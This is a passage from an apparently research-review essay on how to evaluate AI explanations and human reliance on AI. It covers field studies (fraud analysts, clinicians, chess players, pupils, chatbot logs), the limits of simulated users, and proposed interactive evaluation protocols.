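In the meal and exercise experiments, and in those by Liu and colleagues, people took the final test within minutes of the AI's last explanation. Testing this soon could overstate lasting benefits or lasting harms. Trattner points to research on learning in which easier practice improved short-term performance without producing the best long-term retention, so the benefit of a contrastive explanation might fade within a week. The reluctance to work that people seem to feel just after losing an AI might also be gone by the next morning.

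Some evidence, such as school results and detection rates in colonoscopy, covers longer periods, but it concerns access to AI. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework showed lasting deficits. None of this evidence separates the effect of explanations from the effect of having answers available on demand.

Of the experiments described here, only the one on health claims both randomised how an AI presented its reasoning and tested people on a later day. It assigned 552 US adults to practise on ten claims in one of three ways. One group saw the AI's verdict before making a judgement, another saw evidence and had to commit to a judgement before the verdict appeared, and the third worked from sources. After a median of eight days, 474 returned and judged 16 new claims with evidence but no AI.

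People who saw the evidence first did no better than people who saw the verdict first, and may have done worse (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.002). If the verdict-first group had been right 70% of the time, the evidence-first group would have been right about 65% of the time, with a range from 59% to 70%. The result is too uncertain to show either that evidence-first practice is worse or that the two are equivalent. The groups also differed in how often they could revise their answers and how much feedback they received, so the order alone may not explain any difference between them. Because everyone practised in some way, the experiment can't show whether either version of the AI left people better or worse at judging claims than they would have been without practice.

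## Field studies and records of use

The experiments that took the AI away mostly tested laypeople, often within minutes after they last used it. Field studies can follow professionals at work, and records of use can go back years. But people at work usually choose when to use an AI, and other conditions change too, so it is harder to tell what caused an effect. Very few field studies compare people who see explanations with people who see only the AI's output.

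### Fraud analysts

In 2021, Jesus and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts review credit-card orders from a large online merchant, and concluded that explanations of an AI's risk score made the analysts more accurate. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), with the same analysts and merchant but new orders and a more realistic set-up.

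In the first experiment, half of the orders were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the analysts' usual work. The analysts could only accept or reject an order, although they can normally also pass it to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the real fraud rate and the third option. They also used 500 orders per condition, up from 200 or 300, and added two sham explanations. One listed random features of the order and the other irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in its timestamp.

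The first experiment had scored accuracy, which treats a $10 mistake like a $1,000 one. The new one scored the share of possible revenue that mistakes cost the merchant:

loss = (0.8 × legitimate orders rejected + 3 × fraudulent orders approved) / (4 × all legitimate orders)

Each term is a total in dollars. A legitimate order counts for four times its value because the customer may come back, and an approved fraud costs three times its value because it can bring penalties and attract more fraud. If all orders had the same value, approving every one would be 85% accurate, more accurate than the analysts were in any condition, but would lose 13% of the possible revenue.

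| Shown to the analysts | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% |
| Details and risk score | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% |
| The same, with TreeSHAP explanation | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter explanation | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% |
| The same, with LIME explanation | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% |
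| The same, with random features | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| The same, with irrelevant features | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |

The risk score made the analysts faster, mainly because they referred fewer orders to a senior colleague, and the study counted each referral as ten minutes. None of the three real explanations significantly improved their decisions, and two of them slowed the analysts down by about 15 seconds per order. The analysts still felt more confident with real explanations than with the score alone. Sham explanations did not raise their confidence in this way, so the analysts could apparently tell that the shams were useless.

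The new measure of success can't be the whole reason for the different result, because explanations made no significant difference to ordinary accuracy either. The realistic fraud rate or the option to pass on doubtful orders may have mattered, or the first result may have been a fluke. Amarasinghe and colleagues made all of these changes at once, so their experiment can't show which simplification had distorted the earlier result. Its estimates for fraud are also less precise than 500 orders would suggest, since only about 75 orders in each condition were fraudulent.

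The sequence of the conditions could also explain some of the results. All three analysts saw the details alone first, then the score, then the explanations, with the sham ones last. They approved 81% of orders with the score alone. In every later condition, including the two with sham explanations, they approved more orders (82% to 86%) and caught less fraud. They may have become more lenient as the experiment went on. Randomly assigning a condition to each order would remove this problem.

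Giving each analyst some orders with explanations and some without would make it impossible to study habits, because an analyst who became careless through seeing explanations would also be careless with the other orders. To detect that, researchers would have to assign different analysts to work with and without explanations for months, and this merchant had only three analysts. The analysts also pointed out that at work they learn from feedback on their decisions, which the experiment did not give them.

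### A screening clinic for infants

In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a team of developers for 18 months as they built a system for a Norwegian hospital. The system estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Clinicians can usually diagnose this movement disorder with confidence only between the ages of one and two. Three clinicians tried the system on nine infants, and a researcher spent 73 hours observing them.

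The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they wanted and got no useful answers. Then they showed the clinicians predictions without explanations and waited for questions. The system predicted a 1% risk for the second infant, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what in the video had led to the prediction. The developers also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second passage until all three saw the same sign. From the third infant on, the system therefore showed a graph of the predicted risk for each five seconds of video, so that clinicians could replay the worrying parts and judge for themselves.

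The developers expected to need methods such as LIME or heat maps, but the clinicians never asked how the model worked. They wanted to compare its judgement with their own. This fits the cost-benefit account from the maze experiments, since the graph makes checking easier by showing where in the video to look.

Whether the graph improved decisions is unknown. The hospital let clinicians see a prediction only after they had decided on treatment, and Sporsem and colleagues do not compare the predictions with later diagnoses. The clinicians may also have trusted the system because it agreed with them about nearly every infant, not because of the graph. To separate the effect of the graph from the effect of agreement, researchers could show the graph to some clinicians and only the overall risk to others, then follow the infants until a firm diagnosis.

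The system and the clinicians seriously disagreed only about the eighth infant. The system put the risk at 76%, while the clinicians saw little risk. One clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment, and the infant did not do very well on it. The clinicians kept to their conclusion but decided to watch the child more closely. That could be a sensible response to a second opinion or the beginning of deference to the system, and a single case can't show which. Sporsem and colleagues warn that the graph could create an illusion of understanding. It shows when the model detects risk but not why, so a clinician who notices a clenched fist at that moment may wrongly assume that the fist caused the detection.

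Development took eighteen months, but the clinicians who tested the explanation saw only nine predictions between them, fewer than one participant in an online experiment might see in ten minutes. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the system and were interviewed for the study, and one of them may profit from the system's sale.

### Years with a planning system

In *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics experts with much more experience, some of whom had used the same AI planner since its introduction several years earlier. They came to trust it although they could easily name its faults. Inconsistent behaviour disrupted their trust, as did frequent attempts to improve the system, which made it harder to understand and control. Explanations may have the same problem over a long period, because what users learn from them about one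 version of a model may be false of the next.

The experts sometimes overrode decisions they knew were correct to protect their colleagues' well-being, which is underreliance by the usual definition. In a hypothetical case, a planner who refuses to give a tired driver an efficient but exhausting route is probably making a good decision by a standard that the AI's score doesn't include. The interviews were more informative here than a log of overrides, which would not have distinguished such decisions from mistaken ones.

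Interviews with long-term users can mislead because people who couldn't stand the planner may have left or moved to other work. Those who remain would then report growing trust even if nobody's trust had grown. Following everyone from the day the planner arrived, including those who later left, would rule out departures as the cause.

When the correct answer later becomes known, records can show whether overriding the AI helped. *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, from the German university KLU, describes an analysis by researchers there and in Eindhoven of 30 million forecasts for a European grocery retailer. On average, planners who changed the AI's forecasts did not make them more accurate. They tended to adjust for the weather or a discount that the AI had already taken into account. Comparing the original and changed forecasts for the same product would rule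 out the explanation that planners simply stepped in on the hardest products. A short explanation listing what the forecast already includes might prevent this double counting, although the analysis did not test one.

### Chess players who choose their feedback

The remaining evidence concerns AI use in general. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied 52,251 people on the chess site Lichess, where players can have an AI analyse a finished game. The AI rates each move and shows what the best one would have been. Players don't have this help during a game, so their later games show how well they play without it.

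The chess site Lichess records whether someone has requested analysis of a game, but not who requested it. Riedl and Bogert therefore used 403,010 games against chess programs, where the request almost certainly came from the only human player. Players requested analysis after about 21% of wins but only 11% of losses. Stronger players were more willing than others to request analysis of their losses.

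Riedl and Bogert found no overall relation between the number of games a player had analysed and how accurately they later played. However, each analysed loss was associated with a rise of 0.05 percentage points in later accuracy, and each analysed win with an equal fall. Ambitious players may both study their defeats and improve for other reasons. When Riedl and Bogert adjusted for this self-selection, both associations shrank to practically zero.

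Their adjustment needs a variable that affects whether people use the analysis but has no other connection to how well they play. They used two. One was the number of games that other players analysed on the same day, as a sign of whether the service was working. The other was whether the player had ever used the feature before, on the reasoning that people can't use what they don't know about. The second variable is doubtful, because keen players probably discover the feature sooner. The study gives good reason to distrust the apparent benefit of analysing losses, but it doesn't prove that the benefit is zero. The site could settle the question by showing the analysis automatically to randomly chosen players and comparing them with the others.

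Most experiments show an explanation with every piece of advice, but these players chose when to open one, and did so mainly when things had gone well. If people at work do the same, an explanation that helps in an experiment may help little in practice.

### Colonoscopy and school exams

Evidence that experienced professionals lose a skill is rare. Trattner summarises one such study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after several centres introduced it. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

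A change in which patients were examined without AI could have lowered the detection rate even if the doctors' skill stayed the same. Suppose doctors always find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk ones. If high-risk patients made up 42% of unassisted examinations before the AI arrived and 12% afterwards, perhaps because doctors preferred to use the AI for them, the detection rate would fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the fall, as could changes in staff or workload.

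A better study would introduce the AI at different centres on randomly chosen dates and examine a random share of patients without it throughout. If unassisted detection fell only at centres that had introduced the AI, the mix of patients or a general trend could not easily explain the drop.

The school data come closer to this design. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) used 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county. The share of pupils who reported using generative AI rose from almost zero in 2022 to about 80% in June 2025. Pupils started using it at different times, and the researchers compared the change in their scores after they started with the change over the same months among pupils who never used it.

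Within about six months, homework scores rose by 18% of their pre-AI average, and the time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Judged by homework alone, the AI would have seemed to help pupils, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. Scores on the high-school and university entrance exams fell by 24% and 18%, respectively. These exams cover several years of material, so the full drop appeared only after about two years, and a one-term study would have missed most of it.

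Pupils chose when to start using AI, so their scores may have fallen because they were losing interest in school at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues respond that users and non-users had nearly identical scores and trends beforehand. They also found only five non-users whose exam scores fell by more than 20% over six months. If loss of interest often caused drops that large, they should have appeared in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used AI. Loss of interest is therefore unlikely to explain more than a small part of the drop. The evidence on entrance exams is weaker because pupils take them only once or twice, so there is no earlier trend to check.

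The starting dates come from pupils' own reports, and the effect is strikingly large. A fall of 1.4 standard deviations would take a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. The effect is this large partly because scores averaged over seven to nine subjects vary less than scores in a single subject. Other tools and settings give different results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises a trial in Sierra Leone in which classes that used an AI designed for guided learning did 0.26 standard deviations better on a maths test taken without it.

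About 81% of the Chinese pupils who used AI finished their homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that they were probably copying answers. Those who spent as long on it as non-users lost little in the exams. Chatbots usually show how they reached an answer, so these pupils may have read the worked solutions while the others did not. But the records don't show what anyone read. Pupils who take their time may also differ in other ways, although Strömberg and colleagues found no difference in their earlier marks.

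Randomly assigning access would remove the self-selection. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), volunteers from a university course on mathematical proofs were randomly assigned to get an AI system after either the first or the second midterm exam. Their scores on the second midterm, which they took without AI, allow a fair comparison between the groups. However, the study's analysis of how students used the system covers the weeks after both groups had it, so that analysis is again open to self-selection.

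### Donated conversations

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined how people ask chatbots personal questions. Fifty-two people let a language model sort 140,834 messages they had sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The researchers distinguished requests for a verdict, such as asking whether a manager's criticism was unfair, from requests for help with thinking, such as asking what might make it fair or unfair.

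Among personal questions, the odds that a given person asked for a verdict rose by about 40% a year. Someone who asked for a verdict in half of their personal questions would do so in about 58% of them a year later. But these requests did not clearly increase as a share of all messages, partly because people asked the AI less often to write personal messages for them.

Most participants misjudged their own habits. Before seeing the results, they ranked eight ways of using a chatbot, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named the one they used most. Random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. Some may have interpreted the categories differently from how the model applied them when sorting the messages. Still, nearly all accepted its analysis as accurate when they saw it, and 19 said they intended to ask for fewer verdicts. If people misjudge their chatbot use this badly, researchers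 can't rely on questionnaires to detect a growing habit.

However, people who ask for a verdict may not follow it. Cheng and colleagues say that they measured only requests for a verdict and that chat records often don't show what the person did next. The trend could also reflect a change in the questions, since people may have brought the chatbot more serious decisions as it became more capable.

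The donors were also a selected group. Cheng and colleagues invited 139 people who regularly used chatbots for personal matters, and 87 did not complete the study. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which analyses conversations with AI companions, 167 of 303 surveyed users agreed to share their chats and 130 supplied usable ones. People with the most troubling conversations may be the least willing to share them.

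Random assignment deals with some of these problems. Cheng and colleagues also analysed messages from an experiment in which 1,015 people were randomly assigned to talk for three weeks with a chatbot that flattered them, contradicted them or did neither. Requests for verdicts made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the contradicting one and 4.4% to the one that did neither, so the chatbot's manner affected what people asked of it. The differences did not grow detectably over the three weeks, so there was no sign that people were forming a habit.

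### What logs leave out

A hospital's log of how often a doctor accepts an AI's advice can't show whether the doctor is catching the AI's errors unless someone also records which advice was right. Suppose the AI was right in 80% of cases in January, and the doctor accepted its advice in exactly those cases. By December, the doctor was accepting 90% of its advice. If an update had made the AI right 90% of the time, the doctor could still be catching every error. If the AI had not improved, the doctor must now be accepting at least half of its wrong advice.

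How easily researchers can find out whether a decision was right depends on the work. They can eventually check a grocery forecast against sales figures, and they can rate every chess move with a program far stronger than any human. But when an analyst rejects an order, the merchant may never learn whether it was fraudulent, and an adenoma that nobody saw is not recorded in the patient's file. Many personal questions have no agreed right answer.

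Logs are also poor evidence of whether someone used an explanation. They can record that a user opened it and how long it stayed on the screen, but not whether the user read it. Users may also read an explanation without using it. The fraud analysts slowed down about as much for irrelevant explanations as for real ones, so they presumably looked at both. To find out whether an explanation's content affected a decision, researchers have to vary the content, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did.

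A log of assisted work also doesn't show what the user could have done alone. Outages provide little evidence of this because they are rare and may fall at unusually busy times. The chess and school studies could provide some evidence about skill because unassisted games and closed-book exams were already part of those activities. In a job where the AI is always on, the employer would have to arrange for people to work without it.

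## Simulated users in place of people

Following people for months is expensive, and it would be hard to justify letting doctors lose a skill just to measure how quickly that happens. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that controlled trials of chatbots typically last only weeks and lose participants. A simulated user, a language model that plays the part of a person, avoids these problems. Researchers can run one overnight, repeat a session with a single detail changed, and expose it to things that might harm a person. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), simulated users chat with an assistant about everyday matters and later act out a mental health crisis, to test when and how fully the assistant responds.

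### Building and validating a simulated user

The simplest simulated user is a language model prompted to play a particular person and shown what a participant would see, such as a case, the AI's advice and an explanation. Researchers record its answer and repeat the process with some randomness so that the answers vary. More elaborate simulated users hold a conversation with the AI under test, have a personality based on someone's real chat logs, or get extra training on real conversations.

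To validate a simulator, researchers give people the same tasks and compare the results, using data that was not used to build it. How closely the results must match depends on the simulator's purpose. Wang and Hu (2026) point out in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* that a simulator used for screening only has to put the conditions in the right order, but one that replaces a human experiment must also get the size of the differences and the overall level right. Suppose people accept 40% of wrong advice without an explanation and 60% with one. A simulator that gives 5% and 10% has the order right but makes serious overreliance look minor.

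### Repeating explanation studies with models

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models in place of the human participants. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, though how well they matched people varied from model to model.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, ran a much broader test, using five earlier human studies and 14 models that process both text and images. They compared how models and people ranked the conditions, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

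| Purpose of the explanation | What people did in the original study | Models with a positive correlation | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | Health professionals edited training data using one of three dashboards | 12 of 14 | 0.57 |
| Teaching | Laypeople learned about blood alcohol levels with counterfactual, causal or no explanations | 13 of 14 | 0.71 |
| Reliance | Laypeople predicted incomes with two kinds of explained advice or no AI | 14 of 14 | 0.67 |
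| Recommending action | People imagined a loan refusal and rated proposed changes to their circumstances | 14 of 14 | 0.51 |
| Engagement | People rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | 14 of 14 | 0.76 |

Kenny and colleagues compare the models to badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer. If people's average scores with explanations i and j are μᵢ and μⱼ, and the model's scores are off by εᵢ and εⱼ, the model is sure to keep the order when

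|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

For example, people might score 60% with one explanation and 55% with another, while a model scores 85% and 82%. The model's scores are too high by 25 and 27 points, but the explanations still rank in the same order because these errors differ by only 2 points, less than the 5-point gap between people's scores.

A positive correlation is weak evidence in the first three studies, because each had only three conditions. A random order of three would correlate positively half of the time and match exactly one time in six. The human order may also be partly due to chance. In the teaching study, Kenny and colleagues treat the human order as correct, although people's scores were close (63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%). They also had to adapt the tasks, partly because some of the original materials were unavailable. For the teaching study, they invented new rules because the models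 had probably learned the formula for blood alcohol.

A model that does well on one study may do badly on another. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human order exactly for teaching and reliance, but scored −0.50 for improving a model.

### The reliance test

The reliance test is the most relevant to overreliance. It adapts a 2023 experiment by Valerie Chen and colleagues, in which similar cases were the only type of explanation that improved people's overall performance. In the income task, each model read nine facts about a person, such as age, education and weekly working hours, and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. It judged 416 cases under each of three conditions: without AI advice, with an AI's prediction and LIME's estimate of how much each fact influenced it, and with the prediction and two similar people shown with their incomes. The AI's predictions were right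 in 62.5% of cases.

People had done best with similar cases, second best without AI and worst with feature attributions. Four of the 14 models reproduced this order exactly, while random orders would produce two or three matches. One more had a tie, and the other nine swapped two neighbouring conditions, which would mislead a developer by making either similar cases look worse than no AI or feature attributions look better than no AI. All 14 correlations were still positive, which is unlikely to happen by chance, although the models are not independent because they were trained on much the same text.

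In the biography task, the models had to work out which of five professions a person had. People had done best with similar cases, then with feature attributions, then without AI. But the models were already very accurate without help, so advice from an AI that was right about 63% of the time could do little to improve their answers. Kenny and colleagues therefore left this task out of their main results and reported it separately. That is reasonable, though they decided it after seeing how the models performed. A model that can answer correctly without advice is a poor substitute for a person who needs it, and this problem will become more common as models improve.

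Even the income task shows little about what explanations add. The condition without explanations also had no AI advice, so only the comparison between two types of explanation, similar cases and feature attributions, separates the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. The comparison with people used overall accuracy, which can hide overreliance. The models also received the attributions as text, so the test could not show whether a person would notice or understand a chart.

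Kenny and colleagues found that models agreed with people more often when the human study showed a larger difference between two conditions (a correlation of 0.54 across 26 comparisons). A small human study could detect a large difference anyway. A simulator would replace the most participants when the difference is small, but it is also least reliable then. Asking the same model more questions doesn't solve this, because it gives a more precise estimate of what the model would do, which may differ from what people would do.

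Wang and Hu compared simulated users' reliance rates with people's, although they varied how certain an AI sounded rather than its explanations. In the original experiment, people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. On college mathematics, they relied on 90.1% of answers with strongly confident wording and 14.6% of those with weak wording. One small model playing the user relied on 94.8% and 83.3%, respectively, and another never relied on the AI at all. The most accurate simulator was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

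A less accurate simulator still ranked the 15 combinations of subject and wording much as people had, with a correlation of 0.87. But ranking them by wording alone gives a higher correlation, 0.94, so the simulator may have captured little beyond the obvious fact that people rely more on confident answers. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

### Simulated conversations

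In a conversation, a simulated user also has to decide what to ask, and people often ask in ways that a test designer wouldn't expect. In *ChatBench*, a model's accuracy on each question when tested alone correlated at only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. If using the model through conversation had made no difference, the correlation would have been about 0.9. In more than 300 conversations, people got a question wrong that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. Often people had asked a slightly different question or left out a detail the model needed.

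The researchers then built a simulated user from GPT-4o. It received a question and wrote an opening message to the chatbot. After each reply, it either asked something else or gave a final answer. They trained one version on real conversations that covered 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

| Predictor of people's accuracy on each question | Correlation, people using GPT-4o | Correlation, people using Llama-3.1-8b |
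|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's accuracy alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user was a worse guide than the chatbot's own score, mainly because it made too few mistakes. Training improved it a lot, but for Llama-3.1-8b the trained version was only slightly better than no simulated user.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows that simulated users can give badly misleading results. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.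 The researchers later repeated the experiment with a language model in place of the participants.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated users using a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group did better at naming conditions than people who used chatbots, with 1.76 times the odds of success. Its success rate was therefore at most about 48%. A developer who had tested only simulated users would have seen a 60.7% success rate and wrongly concluded that the chatbots helped.

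Instructions to act as if they had no medical knowledge did not make the simulated patients behave like real ones. In a sample of 30 real conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description of the problem. The simulated users also varied much less than real people. For 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and medical problem, either all ten simulated users chose the right care or none did. The simulation's success at naming conditions for a given problem was unrelated to people's success, so its results were not a reliable guide to which problems were harder.

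### Cooperative users and missing groups

These chatbots are from 2024, but more capable models do not necessarily simulate users more realistically. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both used the same AI customer-service agent for the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The study scored each simulator from 0 to 100 for similarity to people in conversation, task results and ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

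The simulators were too cooperative. People wrote short messages 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. Simulators also gave more information at once and complained less. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Four models specially trained to imitate people or users still did not match people's behavior, and a prompt based on the study's own findings made GPT-5-mini less similar to people overall.

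Zhou and colleagues found that one simulator, GPT-5.1, rated the agent higher than people did for seeming human and for being worth using again, but slightly lower for task success. A developer who used it to measure satisfaction with an explanation could therefore get an inflated score.

A simulator may also represent some people better than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used 18 retail tasks of the same kind and calculated the average gap between the agent's success with simulated users and with real ones at each level of difficulty. In the US, the gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% against 50.6%), but the simulated results did not reflect this difference because the same results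 were used for everyone.

Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was 18.9 points for both Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, and 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. Each group had only about 40 people, with four conversations per person, so even a perfect simulator would show a gap of roughly 7 or 8 points by chance. The differences between countries are therefore uncertain. Changing the model that played the user also moved the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

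### Change over weeks

No published study seems to have checked whether simulated users develop habits, tire or lose skills over several weeks as people do. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares simulated office workers with video of a real office over one working week, using five people who were each observed for about four days and activities such as using a computer or having a meal. Giving the simulator statistics about people's real routines made the overall mix of activities more realistic, but the simulated workers switched activities too often and varied too little from day to day. The study did not test how anyone's use of AI changed.

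Other simulations include a loss of skill, but only because their designers built it in. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), each simulated person has a skill level that rises with learning and falls with disuse according to fixed rules. The paper leaves validation against long-term human data to future work. Like the mathematical models of delegation, such a simulation can show what would follow from a given rate of forgetting, but researchers can't use it to find the actual rate.

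Language models seem poorly suited to supplying that missing number. A model that simulates a radiologist who is losing skill normally keeps all its own abilities, so it has to estimate how much worse the radiologist would be and make mistakes to match. It also doesn't get tired after forty scans, although it can write that it is tired. Researchers could check these estimates only against records of real people over the same period, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary. Still, one good set of records might be enough to validate a simulator for similar designs.

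### Uses the evidence supports

Simulated users are most defensible as a way to choose which designs to test on people. Even then, a developer should discard only designs that do clearly worse in simulation. In the income task, results from the 14 models put about 77% of the pairs of conditions in the same order as results from people, counting a tie as half. If that rate held for other designs, a developer who always kept whichever of two designs did better in simulation would discard the one that works better for people nearly a quarter of the time. Kenny and colleagues recommend simulation in addition to human studies, and suggest testing several models and prompt wordings.

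Simulated users can also help to find faults in an AI system. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a simulated patient who described the symptoms plausibly, the developer has found something to fix, even if the patient was unrealistic in other ways. Finding no faults is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because real users are less cooperative and leave more out. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues sensibly used simulated users to draw out an AI system's human-like behaviour, and real people to measure its effect.

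For broad comparisons of systems, Zhou and colleagues suggest running every task with simulators and a smaller set with people, covering easy and hard tasks in each area, then reporting whether both rank the systems the same way. If several simulators agree, the result doesn't depend on one model, but they could all be too polite in the same way. Researchers still need human participants to estimate how much wrong advice people accept, or whether an explanation makes them more dependent over a year.

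## Proposed protocols for interactive evaluation

The researchers who criticise static tests have also proposed alternatives. Some are general advice about scenarios and measures, and one specifies each phase of an experiment. Most concern chatbots or fact-checking tools, so anyone testing explanations would have to adapt them.

### Scenarios, causal paths and participants

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers three principles for designing an interactive evaluation. The first is to base the scenario on users' goals and how they work with the system. Their goals affect who could be harmed. Some users want to hurt others, some are harmed while seeking help, and some harm a third person by accident, as when a manager trusts the system's biased judgement and turns down a good candidate.

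Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish five modes of use. In collaborative use, the person and the model work on the same thing, such as a report they revise in turns. In directive use, the person hands over a whole task. In assistive use, the person stays in charge and the model makes suggestions. In cooperative use, each makes a separate part; for example, the model draws charts while the person writes the analysis. Explorative use has no set task, as in casual conversation. A radiologist reading an X-ray with a heat map is using the AI assistively. If the hospital later let the AI write some reports by itself, that would be directive use, and the earlier test of the heat map would be a poor guide to it.

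The second principle is to trace a causal path from the model's behaviour to its effect on people. For example, if a heat map nearly always marks the right area, a doctor might spend less time on the rest of the image and, after some months, miss more shadows outside the marked area. Evaluators can then choose something to measure at each step.

| Type of measure | Example for a chatbot | Possible equivalent for a heat map |
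|---|---|---|
| Psychological impact | Satisfaction, or regret about a decision | Doctors' confidence in their own readings |
| Behaviour during use | Number of questions and revisions | Time spent on unmarked parts of the image |
| Behaviour after use | Whether the user makes a donation the AI recommended | Accuracy on later X-rays without the AI |
| Quality of the result | Success at the task | Accuracy of the final report |

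The path also shows what to vary, in this case whether the map appears. Suppose doctors with the map missed more shadows but spent just as long on the unmarked areas as doctors without it. The map would be doing harm, but not by the proposed path, so a redesign based on that path would probably fail. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers derive a testable prediction from each suspected mechanism, such as loss of skill, and compare people alone, the AI alone and the two together over time.

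The third principle concerns the choice among live participants, logs and simulation. Logs are realistic and can be large enough to contain rare events, but they are private, hard to obtain and weak evidence of causes. Experiments with people can establish causes but are expensive and somewhat artificial. Simulations let researchers try dangerous scenarios, but simulated users may not behave like people. The choice is narrower when testing for loss of skill, because a real person has to work without the AI at some point.

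These principles are a useful checklist, but they don't specify a comparison group, number of sessions or sample size, so two teams could follow them and still get results that can't be compared.

### Measuring reliance on conversation and text

The usual measures of reliance assume that an AI gives one piece of advice, that the user accepts or rejects it, and that someone knows the right answer. In their separate paper on overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues identify three gaps in these measures when they are applied to language models. People question and refine a model's answers over many turns, so there may be no single moment of acceptance. A long reply can be partly right, and a user may adopt its argument while rejecting its conclusion. Because people use the same model for programming and for career advice, there is no common standard of success.

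The first proposal is to go beyond measures taken at a single point. Researchers could track how much of the model's output a person adopts from turn to turn, or compute an edit distance, which counts the changes between the user's own draft and the final text. A low count can still reflect a large change in meaning. If a doctor drafts a 200-word report and changes two words after talking to a chatbot, the distance is only 1%, but the edits could include changing "no pneumonia" to "probable pneumonia".

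They also want to judge reliance by its outcomes when a model's output has no clear right answer. Overreliance would then mean relying on the model and not achieving the desired result, and underreliance would mean failing without the model when relying on it would have worked. This approach can cover career advice, but it confuses bad judgement with bad luck. If a model recommends the best available option and that option succeeds 80% of the time, a fifth of the people who sensibly follow the advice will count as overreliant. Underreliance is even harder to identify, because researchers must estimate what would have happened if the person had relied on the model. Comparing average outcomes between randomly assigned groups avoids both problems, but it doesn't classify individual decisions.

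The remaining suggestion is to collect more measures, such as whether users open sources, ask follow-up questions or become more confident. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose planting errors and comparing how often users rely on answers with how often the answers are right. If users follow 90% of a model's answers on a topic where it is 95% accurate, and 88% on a topic where it is 60% accurate, they are hardly distinguishing between the topics. Planted errors seem the easiest of these ideas to apply to explanations, because they work equally well for a heat map and a paragraph of text.

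### A benchmark of model behaviour

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work with 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Each metric describes something a model should or should not do. In one scenario, a learner wants the model to choose between a design course and a programming course, and on the third turn mentions an approaching deadline. The model passes if it still invites the learner to weigh the options.

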